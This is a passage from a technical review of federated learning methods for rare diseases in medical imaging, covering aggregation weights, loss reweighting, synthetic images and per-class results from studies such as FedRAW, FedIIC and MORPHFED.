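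Over many updates, the gain is smaller than this threefold increase suggests, because the client is often absent. If a rare character makes up 30% of the images at each client that has it, its effective class share is 2% when all clients have equal speeds and weights, and 1% at the slower speeds. FedRAW's weights would raise the share to about 2.5%, assuming that models arrive in random order, which slightly more than offsets the effect of the slower speeds.

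The score depends on the share of a hospital's images that show the rare disease. If the disease appears in 1% of the images instead of 30%, the score is 0.0545 and the weight is 10.8%, hardly more than an equal share. A large general hospital could therefore gain almost no weight from being one of only two hospitals with a disease. The formula does not include hospital size, so a clinic with three cases among ten images gets the same 29% weight as a centre with 3,000 cases among 10,000.

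A few images could also remove the specialist's extra weight. If each of 18 other hospitals had one image with the rare label, perhaps by mistake, coverage would rise from 2 to 20 and the specialist's score would drop to 0.05, the same as the other hospitals'. Hospitals A, B and C from the earlier example all have some cases of the rare disease, so FedRAW would weight them equally even though the disease makes up 20% of C's images and 0.5% of A's.

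FedRAW would also change little on the natural partition of Fed-ISIC2019. With all six centres in the buffer, the class percentages from Leclercq and colleagues give weights between 15.8% for New York and 18.2% for Queensland, compared with 16.7% for equal weights. Squamous cell carcinoma's share would rise from 2.0% to 2.1%, and dermatofibroma's would stay at 0.9%. The weights differ little because even the diagnoses with the lowest coverage are present at three of the six centres.

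### Results on skin lesions

For their skin lesion tests, Bajpai and colleagues created a partition with much lower coverage. They divided HAM10000 (seven diagnoses) and ISIC 2019 (eight diagnoses) among 30 artificial clients. Two clients had all the dermatofibromas, two others had all the vascular lesions, and each common diagnosis was spread over 20 clients. The four clients with rare diagnoses were again the slow ones. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. Rare-class accuracy is the average recall on the two rare diagnoses.

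| | HAM10000, all images | HAM10000, rare classes | ISIC 2019, all images | ISIC 2019, rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Synchronous** | | | | |
| FedAvg | 81.0 | 64.8 ± 6.9 | 73.0 | 64.9 ± 3.2 |
| q-FedAvg, $q = 5$ | 63.5 | 20.3 ± 5.1 | 24.2 | 12.3 ± 13.3 |
| **Asynchronous** | | | | |
| FedBuff | 75.1 | 12.9 ± 15.6 | 69.4 | 22.3 ± 2.5 |
| FedFa | 75.3 | 12.8 ± 14.2 | 68.0 | 29.6 ± 1.9 |
| CA2FL | 76.2 | 45.3 ± 15.5 | 67.1 | 42.0 ± 0.7 |
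| FedRAW | 75.7 | 43.2 ± 17.7 | 68.4 | 47.6 ± 1.6 |

FedRAW recognises far more of the rare lesions than FedFa on both datasets, and overall accuracy hardly changes. The ISIC 2019 result is more reliable because HAM10000 has only 23 to 28 test images of each rare class, so one image moves the average by about two points. In the three HAM10000 runs, FedFa scored 3.7%, 1.9% and 32.8%, with only two rare images correct in the first run and one in the second. FedRAW scored higher in every run, at 20.4%, 45.7% and 63.5%, but the size of the gain is very uncertain.

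Part of the gain on ISIC 2019 comes from the model predicting the rare labels more often. The average F1 score of the two diagnoses rose from 39.1% to 49.5%, less than the 18-point rise in recall. Together these figures imply that precision fell from roughly 58% to 52%. That drop seems small given that the model found nearly half of the rare lesions instead of three in ten.

The benefit to the hospitals was smaller. On ISIC 2019, the shared model's accuracy on local test images from clients with rare diagnoses rose from 63.9% to 66.8%. Most of these clients' images show common diseases, so a large gain in class fairness can raise their overall accuracy only slightly.

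Synchronous FedAvg beats every asynchronous method in the table, both overall and on the rare diagnoses, so a federation that can wait for its slowest member would do better to use it. Switching from FedAvg to FedFa lowers rare-class accuracy by 52 points on HAM10000 and 35 on ISIC 2019, and FedRAW recovers just over half of each loss.

Bajpai and colleagues do not report how much time their method saves. At the speeds they simulated, a synchronous round would take a little under three seconds. In that time, asynchronous clients would complete about two and a half times as many local training runs. Hospitals could differ much more in speed, but they usually have days or weeks to train a model.

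### Which change does the work

Bajpai and colleagues also tested FedRAW's two changes separately, again over three runs:

| | Characters, rare classes | HAM10000, rare classes | HAM10000, averages with a rare-class client |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedFa | 6.0 ± 4.0 | 12.8 ± 14.2 | 46.4% |
| One slot per client | 7.9 ± 0.9 | 15.4 ± 10.5 | 57.7% |
| Coverage weights | 35.2 ± 5.1 | 53.8 ± 11.5 | 46.6% |
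| Both (FedRAW) | 30.2 ± 4.2 | 43.2 ± 17.7 | 59.0% |

The weights account for nearly all the improvement. Limiting each client to one slot brings the rare-class clients into more of the averages, but barely raises accuracy on its own. On both datasets, the weights score higher without the slot rule. Bajpai and colleagues argue that the rule makes the gains more consistent between runs, but on HAM10000 the standard deviation is larger with the rule than without it. Three runs with this much variation cannot show that the rule does harm, but the results give little evidence that it helps.

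A smaller buffer can give a single client more of the weight. One client with a score of 0.185 gets 65% of the weight in a buffer of three. At that size, FedRAW raised accuracy on the rare characters from 20.9% to 35.1% but lowered overall accuracy from 77.0% to 68.9%. These figures come from single runs, which vary a lot. With a buffer of ten, FedRAW scored 40.6% on the rare characters in this experiment and between 21.6% and 24.7% in others that apparently used the same settings and random seed.

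### Keeping absent clients in the average

CA2FL, the method that Wang, Cao and colleagues proposed, deals with slow clients by storing the latest update from every client. When the buffer is full, the server moves the shared model along

$$v = \bar h + \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{k \in B} (u_k - h_k),$$

where $u_k$ is client $k$'s new update, $h_k$ is the one the server had stored for it, and $\bar h$ is the average of all the stored updates. With 30 clients and a buffer of ten, a client that has just reported has a weight of 10% on its new update and −6.7% on its old one, or 3.3% in total. A client that has not reported for a long time still has 3.3%, all on its old update. In the bound that Wang and colleagues prove for CA2FL, the term that multiplies delays by differences between clients' data is gone.

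CA2FL therefore includes absent clients in every average but gives no extra weight to rare diseases. It still did about as well as FedRAW on HAM10000, and slightly better in two of the three runs. On ISIC 2019, FedRAW was ahead by 5.6 points. On CIFAR-10, with aeroplanes and frogs as the rare classes, CA2FL scored 44.9% and FedRAW 33.8%, with a standard deviation of 19 points for FedRAW. Both classes have plenty of images, and the clients that had them held about three times as many images as the others, so including those clients in every average may have been enough without extra weight.

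Bajpai and colleagues note that FedRAW stores only ten models, while CA2FL stores 30 updates. The difference matters when the clients are thousands of phones, but a server for six or even 50 hospitals could easily store one update from each. The two methods correct different problems. A server could in principle apply coverage weights to stored updates, but the experiments do not include that combination.

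Chang and colleagues extend the idea in a method called ACE. Whenever any client reports, the server averages the latest stored gradient from every client with equal weights. They split the error of an asynchronous update into random noise, delay and a bias from leaving clients out, and show that averaging over all the clients removes the bias. The model is still trained for equal client weights, and for a rare disease that objective has the same limits as in synchronous training.

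### Why loss-based weights failed

q-FedAvg gives more weight to clients with high losses, so it might be expected to find the clients with rare diseases without any label counts. In these experiments it was worse than plain FedAvg on every dataset. On the handwritten characters, it recognised 0.1% of the rare ones and its overall accuracy fell to 50.3%. On CIFAR-10 its overall accuracy was 9.9%, no better than guessing.

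Those results used $q = 5$, an extreme setting that would give hospital C more than 99.9% of the weight in the earlier example. An overall accuracy at the level of guessing also suggests that training broke down, in which case the result is weak evidence about whether loss is a useful guide to rare classes. But lower settings also did worse than FedAvg. In single runs on the characters, rare-class accuracy was 38.8% with FedAvg, 32.8% at $q = 0.1$ and 16.1% at $q = 1$. A client's average loss depends mostly on its common classes, so the clients with the highest losses need not be the ones with the rare characters. The original algorithm also adjusts the lengths of updates, which may have slowed training as $q$ rose.

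### What the convergence proof covers

Bajpai and colleagues prove that FedRAW converges, but for a different objective from the usual equal average of the clients' errors. Let $\rho_k$ be client $k$'s average weight over time, counting it as zero whenever the client is missing from the buffer. FedRAW then minimises

$$\bar F(w) = \sum_k \rho_k F_k(w).$$

FedFa's objective also has this form, and fast clients have larger $\rho_k$. FedRAW shifts weight towards clients with low-coverage classes, but a client that rarely reports still has a small $\rho_k$, however high its score.

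The bound is on the average squared gradient of $\bar F$, which is zero where no small change in the parameters would lower the error. Most terms in the bound shrink as training continues, but one that depends on the delays does not, so the proof guarantees only that training gets close to such a point. The proof also assumes that the shared model moves a limited distance during any delay, and it does not guarantee that the model recognises a rare disease.

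Unequal weights make one of the shrinking terms larger, because the average depends more on a few clients' random errors. The factor is the largest value of $K \sum_k a_k^2$ over training. It is 1 for equal weights and about 1.4 for the buffer in which one client has 29% of the weight. That buffer's average is about as noisy as an equal average of seven clients instead of ten.

### When coverage weights do not help

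If every client has every class, all the scores are equal and only the slot rule distinguishes FedRAW from FedFa. Bajpai and colleagues confirmed this on the characters with a Dirichlet split at $\alpha = 0.1$, where the overall accuracies were 77.1% and 77.4%. An ordinary split at this setting would leave roughly half the clients without any images of a given character, although the paper says that all clients hold all labels. The scores would still be similar, because coverage would be about the same for every character. The Dirichlet splits usually used to test federated methods are therefore poorly suited to testing FedRAW.

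The method can also fail when the rare classes look alike. With cats and dogs as the rare classes of CIFAR-10, FedRAW's rare-class accuracy averaged 14.4% over three runs (34.4%, 1.4% and 7.5%), compared with 18.5% for FedFa and 26.5% for CA2FL. Even in FedRAW's best run, the model labelled 698 of 1,000 dogs as cats. Clients with rare classes were in FedRAW's buffer more often than in the other methods', so the low accuracy was not due to their absence. Bajpai and colleagues think that strengthening both classes at once made them compete, and that whichever client dominated the buffer early in training decided the outcome. Dermatofibromas and vascular lesions usually look different from each other, but actinic keratosis and squamous cell carcinoma, the two diagnoses with the lowest coverage in Fed-ISIC2019, are closely related and can be hard to tell apart.

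The scores are also fixed at the start, so a hospital that begins to see a new disease during training gets no extra weight for it. The server does not verify the reported shares.

Very slow clients are the hardest case. Bajpai and colleagues increased the time that clients with rare characters needed, relative to the others, and measured accuracy on those characters in single runs:

| Slower by a factor of | Share of updates from rare-class clients, FedRAW | FedFa, rare classes | FedRAW, rare classes |
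|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.4% | 9.9% | 21.6% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 0.3% | 4.8% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

At a factor of 20, each of these clients sent about 11 of the 5,000 models, and they were on average 417 versions out of date. Bajpai and colleagues blame the lack of updates rather than their age, because FedRAW's overall accuracy fell by less than four points as the delays grew. That is weak evidence, since overall accuracy depends mainly on the fast clients. Old models could still be especially harmful under FedRAW because it averages whole models, so giving 29% of the weight to one that started from a much earlier version pulls the shared model back towards that version. At a factor of 10, FedRAW's overall accuracy was 2.9 points below FedFa's.

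Having the disease at more hospitals helped much more. In single runs at the original speeds, FedRAW's accuracy on the rare characters rose from 18.3% when one client had each of them to 52.8% when ten did. The formula gives such clients less extra weight as coverage rises, so the improvement must come mainly from having them in the average more regularly. A small federation could get the same regularity by giving each hospital its own slot in the buffer. Every average would then include every hospital's latest model, however rarely it reported.

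## Correcting the imbalance inside each hospital instead

Hospitals can also correct for rare diseases during local training by changing the loss function. Unlike an aggregation weight, the loss can treat each image differently, so it can help the model recognize a rare disease even if every hospital has the same mix of diagnoses.

### Three losses and one rare image

For an image whose correct label is $y$, the ordinary loss is $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives that label. The usual alternatives are

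$$\text{class-weighted: } -\alpha_y \ln p_y, \qquad \text{focal: } -(1-p_y)^{\gamma} \ln p_y, \qquad \text{balanced softmax: } -\ln \frac{n_y e^{s_y}}{\sum_j n_j e^{s_j}}.$$

Here $s_j$ is the model's score for class $j$, $n_j$ is the number of training images of that class, and $\alpha_y$ and $\gamma$ are settings.

Hospital B from the earlier example has 99 images of the common disease for each image of the rare one. The model gave the rare disease a probability of 20% on true cases and 2% on other images. A local step with the ordinary loss lowered the rare disease's score on a typical case. The table shows the same calculation for each loss, with results in multiples of the step size.

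| | Rise from one rare image | Fall from 99 common images | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.80 | 0.99 | −0.19 |
| Class-weighted, 99 to 1 | 79.2 | 0.99 | +78.2 |
| Focal, $\gamma = 2$ | 0.92 | 0.001 | +0.92 |
| Balanced softmax | 1.00 | 0.01 | +0.99 |

Class weighting multiplies each rare image's effect by 99. *Balanced Meta-Softmax for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2020) points out that weights this large can make training unstable. *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples* (2019) softens the weights by replacing each class's image count $n$ with $(1-\beta^n)/(1-\beta)$. It assumes that the more images a class has, the more each new one repeats what the earlier ones cover. At $\beta = 0.999$, hospital B's rare images would count 52 times as much as its common ones instead of 99.

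*Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) introduced the focal loss for detecting objects in pictures that are mostly background. It weights each image by how poorly the model predicts its label, regardless of class. The model already gives the common images a 98% probability of belonging to their correct class, so their effect on training shrinks about 840-fold. But a rare disease that is easy to recognise loses influence in the same way, and an image with a wrong label keeps nearly all of its influence because the model predicts that label poorly.

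Balanced softmax, which Ren and colleagues introduced, includes the class counts during training and omits them at prediction. The scores then reflect how an image looks but not how common each disease is. If each disease looks the same everywhere, the same scores minimize this loss at hospitals A and C, even though the rare disease makes up 0.5% of A's images and 20% of C's. This removes one cause of drift. Without the counts, however, the model treats the two diseases as equally common, which overestimates the odds of the rare one 199-fold at hospital A. Hospital A can correct this by including its own counts when it uses the model.

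This loss also keeps local training from lowering the scores of classes missing from the hospital's data, but Guo and colleagues found that this is not enough to stop a model from forgetting those classes.

### Beyond the ceiling on class shares

If a hospital weights each class by the inverse of its count, every disease in its data gets an equal share of the hospital's loss. On Fed-ISIC2019, with hospitals weighted by dataset size, this would raise the effective share of dermatofibroma from 1.0% to 12.8% and that of squamous cell carcinoma from 2.6% to 9.7%. Both shares are higher than changing the aggregation weights alone could achieve.

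This correction also reduces the effective sample size. Hospital B's 1,500 images would be equivalent to about 59, because half of the loss would depend on 15 of them. Real archives are more imbalanced. Wicaksana and colleagues report counts for the MoleMax archive that include 3,720 moles and two basal cell carcinomas, so each carcinoma would count 1,860 times as much as a mole.

Applying two corrections at the same hospital can also overcorrect. Ren and colleagues found that balanced softmax sometimes did worse when they also sampled every class equally often. They showed that, late in training, the combination weights classes by roughly $1/n^2$ instead of $1/n$. At hospital B, the ratio of class weights would be 9,801 to 1.

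### FedIIC: better features for rare diseases

Reweighting five images does not make them more varied. If a hospital took all five of its dermatofibroma photographs in the same light, its model may learn to recognise the light. *FedIIC* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) is therefore designed to improve the model's features as well as its last layer. It changes local training in three ways and leaves the server's averaging as it is.

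The first change adds a contrastive loss to each hospital's training. The hospital makes two altered copies of each image, then trains the model to give images of the same disease similar features and images of different diseases different ones. Pairs of images from rare classes have a stronger effect on training.

The second links the hospitals through a shared set of reference vectors, one per disease. The server derives them from the last layer's class vectors, spreads them apart and sends them to the hospitals. Each hospital pulls an image's features towards the reference vector for its disease and away from all the others, including those for diseases it has never seen. Training therefore pushes other lesions' features away from the dermatofibroma vector even at a hospital with no dermatofibroma images, which balanced softmax does not do.

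The third change subtracts a margin from each class's score during training:

$$\delta_y = \ln \frac{\bar\ell_y^{\,0.25}}{\pi(y)},$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the class's share of the hospital's images and $\bar\ell_y$ is its average loss over the federation. Without $\bar\ell_y$ this would be balanced softmax. With it, a disease whose loss is 16 times as high as another's gets the same treatment as if it were half as common.

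Wu and colleagues tested the method on ISIC 2019 skin lesions divided among 10 clients and on brain scans with five types of haemorrhage divided among 20, both with Dirichlet splits at $\alpha = 1$. These are the results in percent as they added each part:

| | Skin, balanced accuracy | Skin, F1 | Brain, balanced accuracy | Brain, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 49.4 | 54.3 | 73.8 | 77.4 |
| Margins | 50.7 | 42.1 | 81.3 | 76.5 |
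| Margins, contrast within hospitals | 51.3 | 43.8 | 82.0 | 82.7 |
| Margins, shared reference vectors | 75.8 | 76.6 | 83.8 | 82.4 |
| All three | 78.8 | 78.1 | 84.2 | 84.7 |

On skin lesions, the margins alone raised balanced accuracy by about one point but cut F1 by twelve, which suggests many more false alarms. Nearly all the improvement there came when the reference vectors were added. On brain scans, the margins produced most of the gain in balanced accuracy. Wu and colleagues did not test the contrastive parts without the margins, so it is unclear whether the method needs the margins for skin lesions.

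The skin-lesion baseline also looks unusually weak. FedProx scored 69.0% just by adding a penalty that keeps local models close to the shared one, so much of FedIIC's 29-point lead over FedAvg may come from steadier training. In a third test, on skin images from five real sources, balanced accuracy rose from 45.2% to 55.1%. The paper doesn't report recall for individual diseases.

The same experiments included CLIMB, which gives more weight to clients likely to have rare classes. Its balanced accuracy was within about one point of FedAvg's on all three datasets. Focal loss did worse than FedAvg on all three.

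### Clusters within each disease

Wicaksana and colleagues also adjust the features, but their method, non-parametric regularisation, uses no reference vectors from the server. Each hospital groups its images of each disease into clusters. Training then pulls an image's features towards the nearest cluster of its own disease and away from clusters of other diseases. Having several clusters per disease allows for lesions that look different but have the same diagnosis.

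In the test on the six natural centres of Fed-ISIC2019, every method used balanced softmax and weighted the centres by size during aggregation. The average of the centres' balanced accuracies was 69.5% for FedAvg and 72.9% with the clusters, with standard deviations of 0.6 points. On brain scans divided among ten artificial clients, the clusters raised this average from 59.8% to 65.4%. Because both models used balanced softmax, these gains are in addition to any from correcting for class counts.

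Some other methods combined less well with balanced softmax. On skin lesions, FedLC scored 67.8% and BalanceFL, which trains on equal numbers of images from each class, scored 66.4%, both below FedAvg. Both methods already correct for class frequencies, so adding balanced softmax may have corrected the same imbalance twice. But FedLC beat FedAvg by 3.9 points on the brain scans, so overcorrection cannot fully explain the results.

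The method still needs enough images to form clusters. On skin lesions, it worked best with four clusters per disease, but the Heine archive has only three vascular lesions, so at least one of its four clusters for that diagnosis was empty.

### Class rarity and client skew in one method

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Vision Transformer with Adaptive Focal Loss for Medical Image Classification*, change both the loss and the aggregation weights. Their method, DAFL, starts from the number of images of other diseases for each image of disease $c$. Let $r_c$ be this ratio over the whole federation and $R_k$ its average over the diseases at hospital $k$. The loss and the weights are

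$$-\left(1 + \tfrac12 R_k + \tfrac12 r_y\right)(1-p_y)^{\gamma} \ln p_y, \qquad a_k = \frac{1/R_k}{\sum_j 1/R_j}.$$

The aggregation rule favours hospitals with an even mix of diagnoses. Hospitals A, B and C would get 2%, 4% and 94% of the weight, which is close to using hospital C alone. If a hospital has no cases of even one diagnosis, its $R_k$ becomes enormous and its weight almost zero. On the natural partition of Fed-ISIC2019, this would effectively exclude New York and two of the three Vienna archives.

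The experiments do not show any of this, because Zhao and colleagues divided each dataset among three clients that differed in size but had nearly the same class mix, so every aggregation weight was about one third.

The loss gives rare diseases less extra weight than its formula suggests. In the skin-lesion data, moles outnumber dermatofibromas 53 to 1, but the factor for a dermatofibroma is only about 3.7 times the factor for a mole (about 70 versus 19). The ratio is small because $R_k$, which is about 35 at every client, adds the same amount to both factors.

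This may explain why the method adds so little to ordinary focal loss. The table gives accuracy in percent, with class-averaged recall in brackets.

| | Ordinary loss | Focal loss | DAFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain haemorrhage | 80.85 (73) | 83.17 (80) | 83.45 (79) |
| Eye disease | 95.43 (95) | 96.04 (95) | 96.63 (96) |
| Skin lesions | 85.42 (79) | 86.79 (81) | 87.19 (81) |

Focal loss alone accounts for most of the gain on brain scans and skin lesions, and about half on the eye images. On skin lesions, DAFL scores 0.4 points higher than focal loss alone, but that is a difference of about ten test images in a single run, and average recall doesn't change. The results table has no row that isolates the effect of the new aggregation weights.

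Zhao and colleagues report one result for a rare diagnosis, 64 of 108 vascular lesions classified correctly, but by their own counts the test set has only 27. Focal loss worked well for them but poorly in the FedIIC experiments, which used brain scans from the same collection, so its performance evidently depends a great deal on the rest of the training setup.

### Synthetic images of rare lesions

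FedSSG, the method in *Federated Medical Image Classification under Class and Domain Imbalance*, gives hospitals new images, whereas a loss can only reuse the ones they have. Before federated training, the server trains an image generator on 12,671 public skin images. Each client then receives 20, 50 or 80 synthetic lesion images, depending on how rare its type of camera is. More of these images show the classes the client has fewest examples of.

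For example, if a client has 150 moles, 10 melanomas, 8 basal cell carcinomas, 3 seborrhoeic keratoses and 2 actinic keratoses, a quota of 20 would give it about five more images of each of the four rarer diagnoses. It would then have about seven actinic keratoses instead of two, but still about 20 moles for each one. The server averages the models with ordinary FedAvg.

With 85 simulated clients, FedSSG raised average accuracy from 79.6% to 82.4% and average F1 from 62.1% to 64.7%. Both the model with FedSSG and the one without it had already trained on the public images. Without that training, the synthetic images lowered F1 from 58.8% to 57.5%. Accuracy rose most for the rarest camera type, from 76.2% to 82.5%. All the accuracies for that camera are consistent with a test set of 80 images, which would make the gain five images.

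The results are grouped by camera, with no scores for individual diagnoses, and the task leaves out dermatofibroma, vascular lesions and squamous cell carcinoma. The public collection has 1,119 actinic keratoses, compared with 409 in the private data. A disease with so many public images is much easier to handle than one that is rare everywhere, because a generator also has to be trained on examples.

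The server does most of the computing, since it trains the generator, but it does this only once. The generator produces images of 64 by 64 pixels, which a second network enlarges, so fine details of a lesion may be missing or invented. Adding more images does not clearly help, since doubling the quotas raised F1 to 65.4% but lowered accuracy to 81.1%.

### Passing classifiers between hospitals

*Shuffle-Diversity Collaborative Federated Learning for Imbalanced Medical Image Analysis*, by Gao, Lan and colleagues, introduces FedSDC, which splits each model into a body that computes features and a head that turns them into a diagnosis. The server averages only the bodies, weighted by dataset size, and randomly redistributes the heads among the hospitals each round. A head trained at a hospital with no images of a certain cell type may then train at one that has them. To classify a new image,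 the system combines the predictions of all the heads by voting.

Gao and colleagues combined three collections of white blood cell images, covering 14 cell types, and divided the images among 15 clients. Each client had five or six cell types, with 20 to 60 training images per type. This setup mainly tests low label coverage. They also used HAM10000 skin lesion images, with 30 test images for each of the seven diagnoses. The table gives accuracy in percent over five runs.

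| | Blood cells, three collections | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg with momentum | 89.5 ± 0.7 | 66.3 ± 1.6 |
| FedSDC | 91.4 ± 0.3 | 68.8 ± 1.0 |
| FedSDC, best heads only | 91.4 ± 0.3 | 70.0 ± 1.1 |

Neither column has separate results for each class. The skin-lesion test set has equal numbers of each diagnosis, so accuracy there is also balanced accuracy. The blood-cell test set contains all the images left over after sampling, so high accuracy on common cell types could hide failures on rare ones. Gao and colleagues describe choosing the best heads by their scores on the target dataset. If that includes test images, the 70.0% is too favourable.

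In their ablation on skin lesions, shuffling raised accuracy only from 56.7% to 57.6%. Accuracy reached 66.3% when they also gave the heads different sizes and added dropout, a standard guard against memorising training images, but this only matches FedAvg with momentum. The rest of the improvement comes from the vote, and combining several classifiers often improves accuracy whether or not the data are imbalanced.

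Training ran for up to 1,500 rounds, while FedIIC used 200 on its two artificial splits. A hospital must also store and run several heads for every diagnosis, although the heads are small compared with the body.

### Combining local corrections with aggregation weights

*Multi-Level Analyzation of Imbalance to Resolve Non-IID-Ness in Federated Learning* provides the clearest test of the combination. It introduced FedBB, whose loss gives more weight to positive images of rare chest X-ray findings and whose aggregation rule is meant to favour hospitals with less skewed data. The table gives mean AUROC in percent for five clients. A smaller Dirichlet parameter makes the clients more unequal in size.

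| | FedAvg | New loss | New loss and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, parameter 1 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 71.8 |
| NIH, parameter 0.5 | 69.0 | 69.3 | 70.9 |
| CheXpert, parameter 1 | 67.8 | 68.5 | 68.8 |
| CheXpert, parameter 0.5 | 66.6 | 66.3 | 68.4 |

Here, combining the weights with the new loss brings a further gain of 0.4 to 2.1 points. But the clients differed in size and had similar mixes of findings, so the weights cannot have helped by raising the share of rare findings. The published formula for skew also divides a set of numbers by their total before adding them up, which gives 1 for every client and therefore equal weights. The gain is therefore better evidence for reducing the influence of large clients than for weighting by class imbalance.

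In other experiments, the aggregation weights helped less or combined poorly with local changes. Adding them to a balanced loss with distillation gained 1.4 points in the Fed-MAS ablation, while restricted softmax made CELM worse on the CIFAR-10 Maverick split. Local corrections can also interfere with each other. On an imbalanced version of CIFAR-100, adding FedLC raised FedAvg's accuracy from 39.7% to 41.1% but lowered the accuracy of MOON, a contrastive method, from 41.0% to 39.6%.

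Full local balancing largely removes the effect of aggregation weights on class shares. If every hospital has all $M$ diseases and gives each an equal share of its loss, every disease's effective share is $1/M$ whatever weights the server uses. The weights still determine how much each hospital's cases influence the model. In the three-hospital example, weighting by size would give hospital A's 40 cases 80% of the influence on the rare disease and hospital C's 100 cases 5%. The federation's 155 rare images would then have an effective sample size of about 57, compared with 89 under equal weights.

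Balancing classes by their counts across the federation, rather than within each hospital, would avoid this. With hospitals weighted by size, all 155 rare images would then count equally and contribute fully. If a disease is missing at some hospitals, aggregation weights can still change its share, but so can the loss.

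## MORPHFED and other tests on data from separate hospitals

Most of the tests so far divided existing image collections among artificial clients, but some researchers have used data from separate hospitals. In nearly all of these studies, the researchers still gathered the data beforehand and simulated the exchange between hospitals on their own computers. The exception is the FeTS brain-tumour project, which has run live networks, but to outline tumours rather than to tell rare diagnoses from common ones.

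### Blood cells from two hospitals

*MORPHFED* (Ansah, Ruffell and colleagues, 2026) trained models to recognise 11 types of white blood cell. One client had images from Johns Hopkins Hospital and the other from Munich University Hospital. A third collection, 12,992 images from the Hospital Clínic in Barcelona, served only as an external test. All three collections are public, and no hospital took part in the training.

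Each client used 60% of its images for training and the rest for validation and testing. Training lasted five rounds, each with five passes through the data. To improve classification of rare cells, both clients used focal loss and sampled those classes more often. Ansah and colleagues compared ResNet-34, a standard image network, with DINOv2-Small, a newer one that had already learned general features from unlabelled images.

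MORPHFED also compared four aggregation methods. FedAvg weighted the clients by size, FedProx added its usual penalty to local training, and FedMedian took the median of the clients' values for each parameter. FedOpt changed how far the server moves the shared model. The table gives results on the combined test set. The macro-F1 scores for pooled training are averages of the published class scores.

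| | ResNet-34, balanced accuracy | ResNet-34, macro-F1 | DINOv2, balanced accuracy | DINOv2, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 56.8% | 0.57 | 55.9% | 0.47 |
| FedMedian | 57.4% | 0.56 | 58.0% | 0.48 |
| FedProx | 55.5% | 0.54 | 57.2% | 0.45 |
| FedOpt | 36.4% | 0.36 | 55.9% | 0.51 |
| Pooled images | 61.7% | 0.57 | 66.5% | 0.62 |

Pooling the images gives the highest balanced accuracy with both networks. With ResNet-34, however, FedAvg matches pooled training on macro-F1.

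With two clients, FedMedian is an ordinary average with half the weight on each, because the median of two numbers is their midpoint. Its results therefore show how equal weighting performs. FedMedian cannot suppress weak signals from the rarest cells any more than equal averaging does here, although Ansah and colleagues suggest that the median suppresses these signals.

It is unclear how much FedAvg differs from FedMedian here, because the paper lists 21,200 images for Johns Hopkins but its counts for the 11 cell types add up to only 9,283. FedAvg would give Johns Hopkins 70% of the weight using the larger total and 51% using the smaller. If the smaller total is right, the two methods are almost the same, and the two-point gap between them with DINOv2 is mostly noise.

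### Rare cells one by one

*MORPHFED* reports results for every class, unlike most of the studies of aggregation weights. The table gives the F1 scores with DINOv2, starting with the cell types that have the fewest test images.

| | Images, Johns Hopkins | Images, Munich | Test images | Johns Hopkins alone | Munich alone | FedMedian | FedOpt | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metamyelocyte | 61 | 9 | 12 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
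| Basophil | 42 | 47 | 18 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Myelocyte | 138 | 25 | 29 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Band neutrophil | 164 | 66 | 36 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Atypical lymphocyte | 350 | 7 | 63 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| Eosinophil | 86 | 254 | 71 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Promyelocyte | 529 | 42 | 97 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
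| Smudged cell | 2,267 | 9 | 381 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Monocyte | 1,030 | 1,074 | 410 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Lymphocyte | 2,705 | 2,362 | 976 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Segmented neutrophil | 1,911 | 5,090 | 1,384 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

FedOpt does better than FedMedian on metamyelocytes, basophils and band neutrophils, three of the four rarest types, but its scores are still low. The test set has only 12 metamyelocytes, so a model that found one of them and raised one false alarm would have an F1 of 0.14. FedOpt may therefore be only one correctly classified cell above a score of zero on this class. It does worse than FedMedian on myelocytes and atypical lymphocytes, and the largest part of its lead in macro-F1 comes from eosinophils.

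Federation does not help every rare type. Johns Hopkins does better alone than with either federated method on atypical lymphocytes, and Munich does better alone on eosinophils. Munich's local model has an average F1 of 0.48 across all classes, the same as FedMedian's. These scores contradict Ansah and colleagues' statement that local training did poorly on all classes. Surprisingly, Munich's model recognises smudged cells better than the Johns Hopkins model, despite having nine examples instead of 2,267.

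Pooled training beats both federated methods on every cell type, so better federated training should be able to improve recognition of the rare types. The per-class scores don't include the federated ResNet-34 models, even though FedAvg with ResNet-34 has a higher macro-F1 than any federated DINOv2 model. FedAvg with ResNet-34 may have been better than FedOpt on some rare cells.

On the Barcelona images, which came from a hospital not used in training, FedMedian and FedOpt both had a balanced accuracy of 67%, slightly higher than the 64% for pooled training. FedMedian scored 0.62 on band neutrophils, compared with 0.30 for pooled training. Pooled training did better on metamyelocytes, the rarest cell in the training data, scoring 0.30 compared with 0.11 for FedOpt and 0.02 for FedMedian.

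### What FedOpt changes

FedOpt does not give more weight to hospitals with rare cells. The server averages the hospitals' changes to the model as usual, then decides separately how far to move each parameter. Let the average change be

$$\Delta_t = \sum_k a_k\,(w_{t+1}^k - w_t).$$

FedAvg adds $\Delta_t$ to the current model. The version of FedOpt in *MORPHFED* treats it as a gradient and applies Adam, a widely used training method. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average of the changes and another of their squares:

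$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\Delta_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\Delta_t^2,$$

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta_s \frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t} + \tau}.$$

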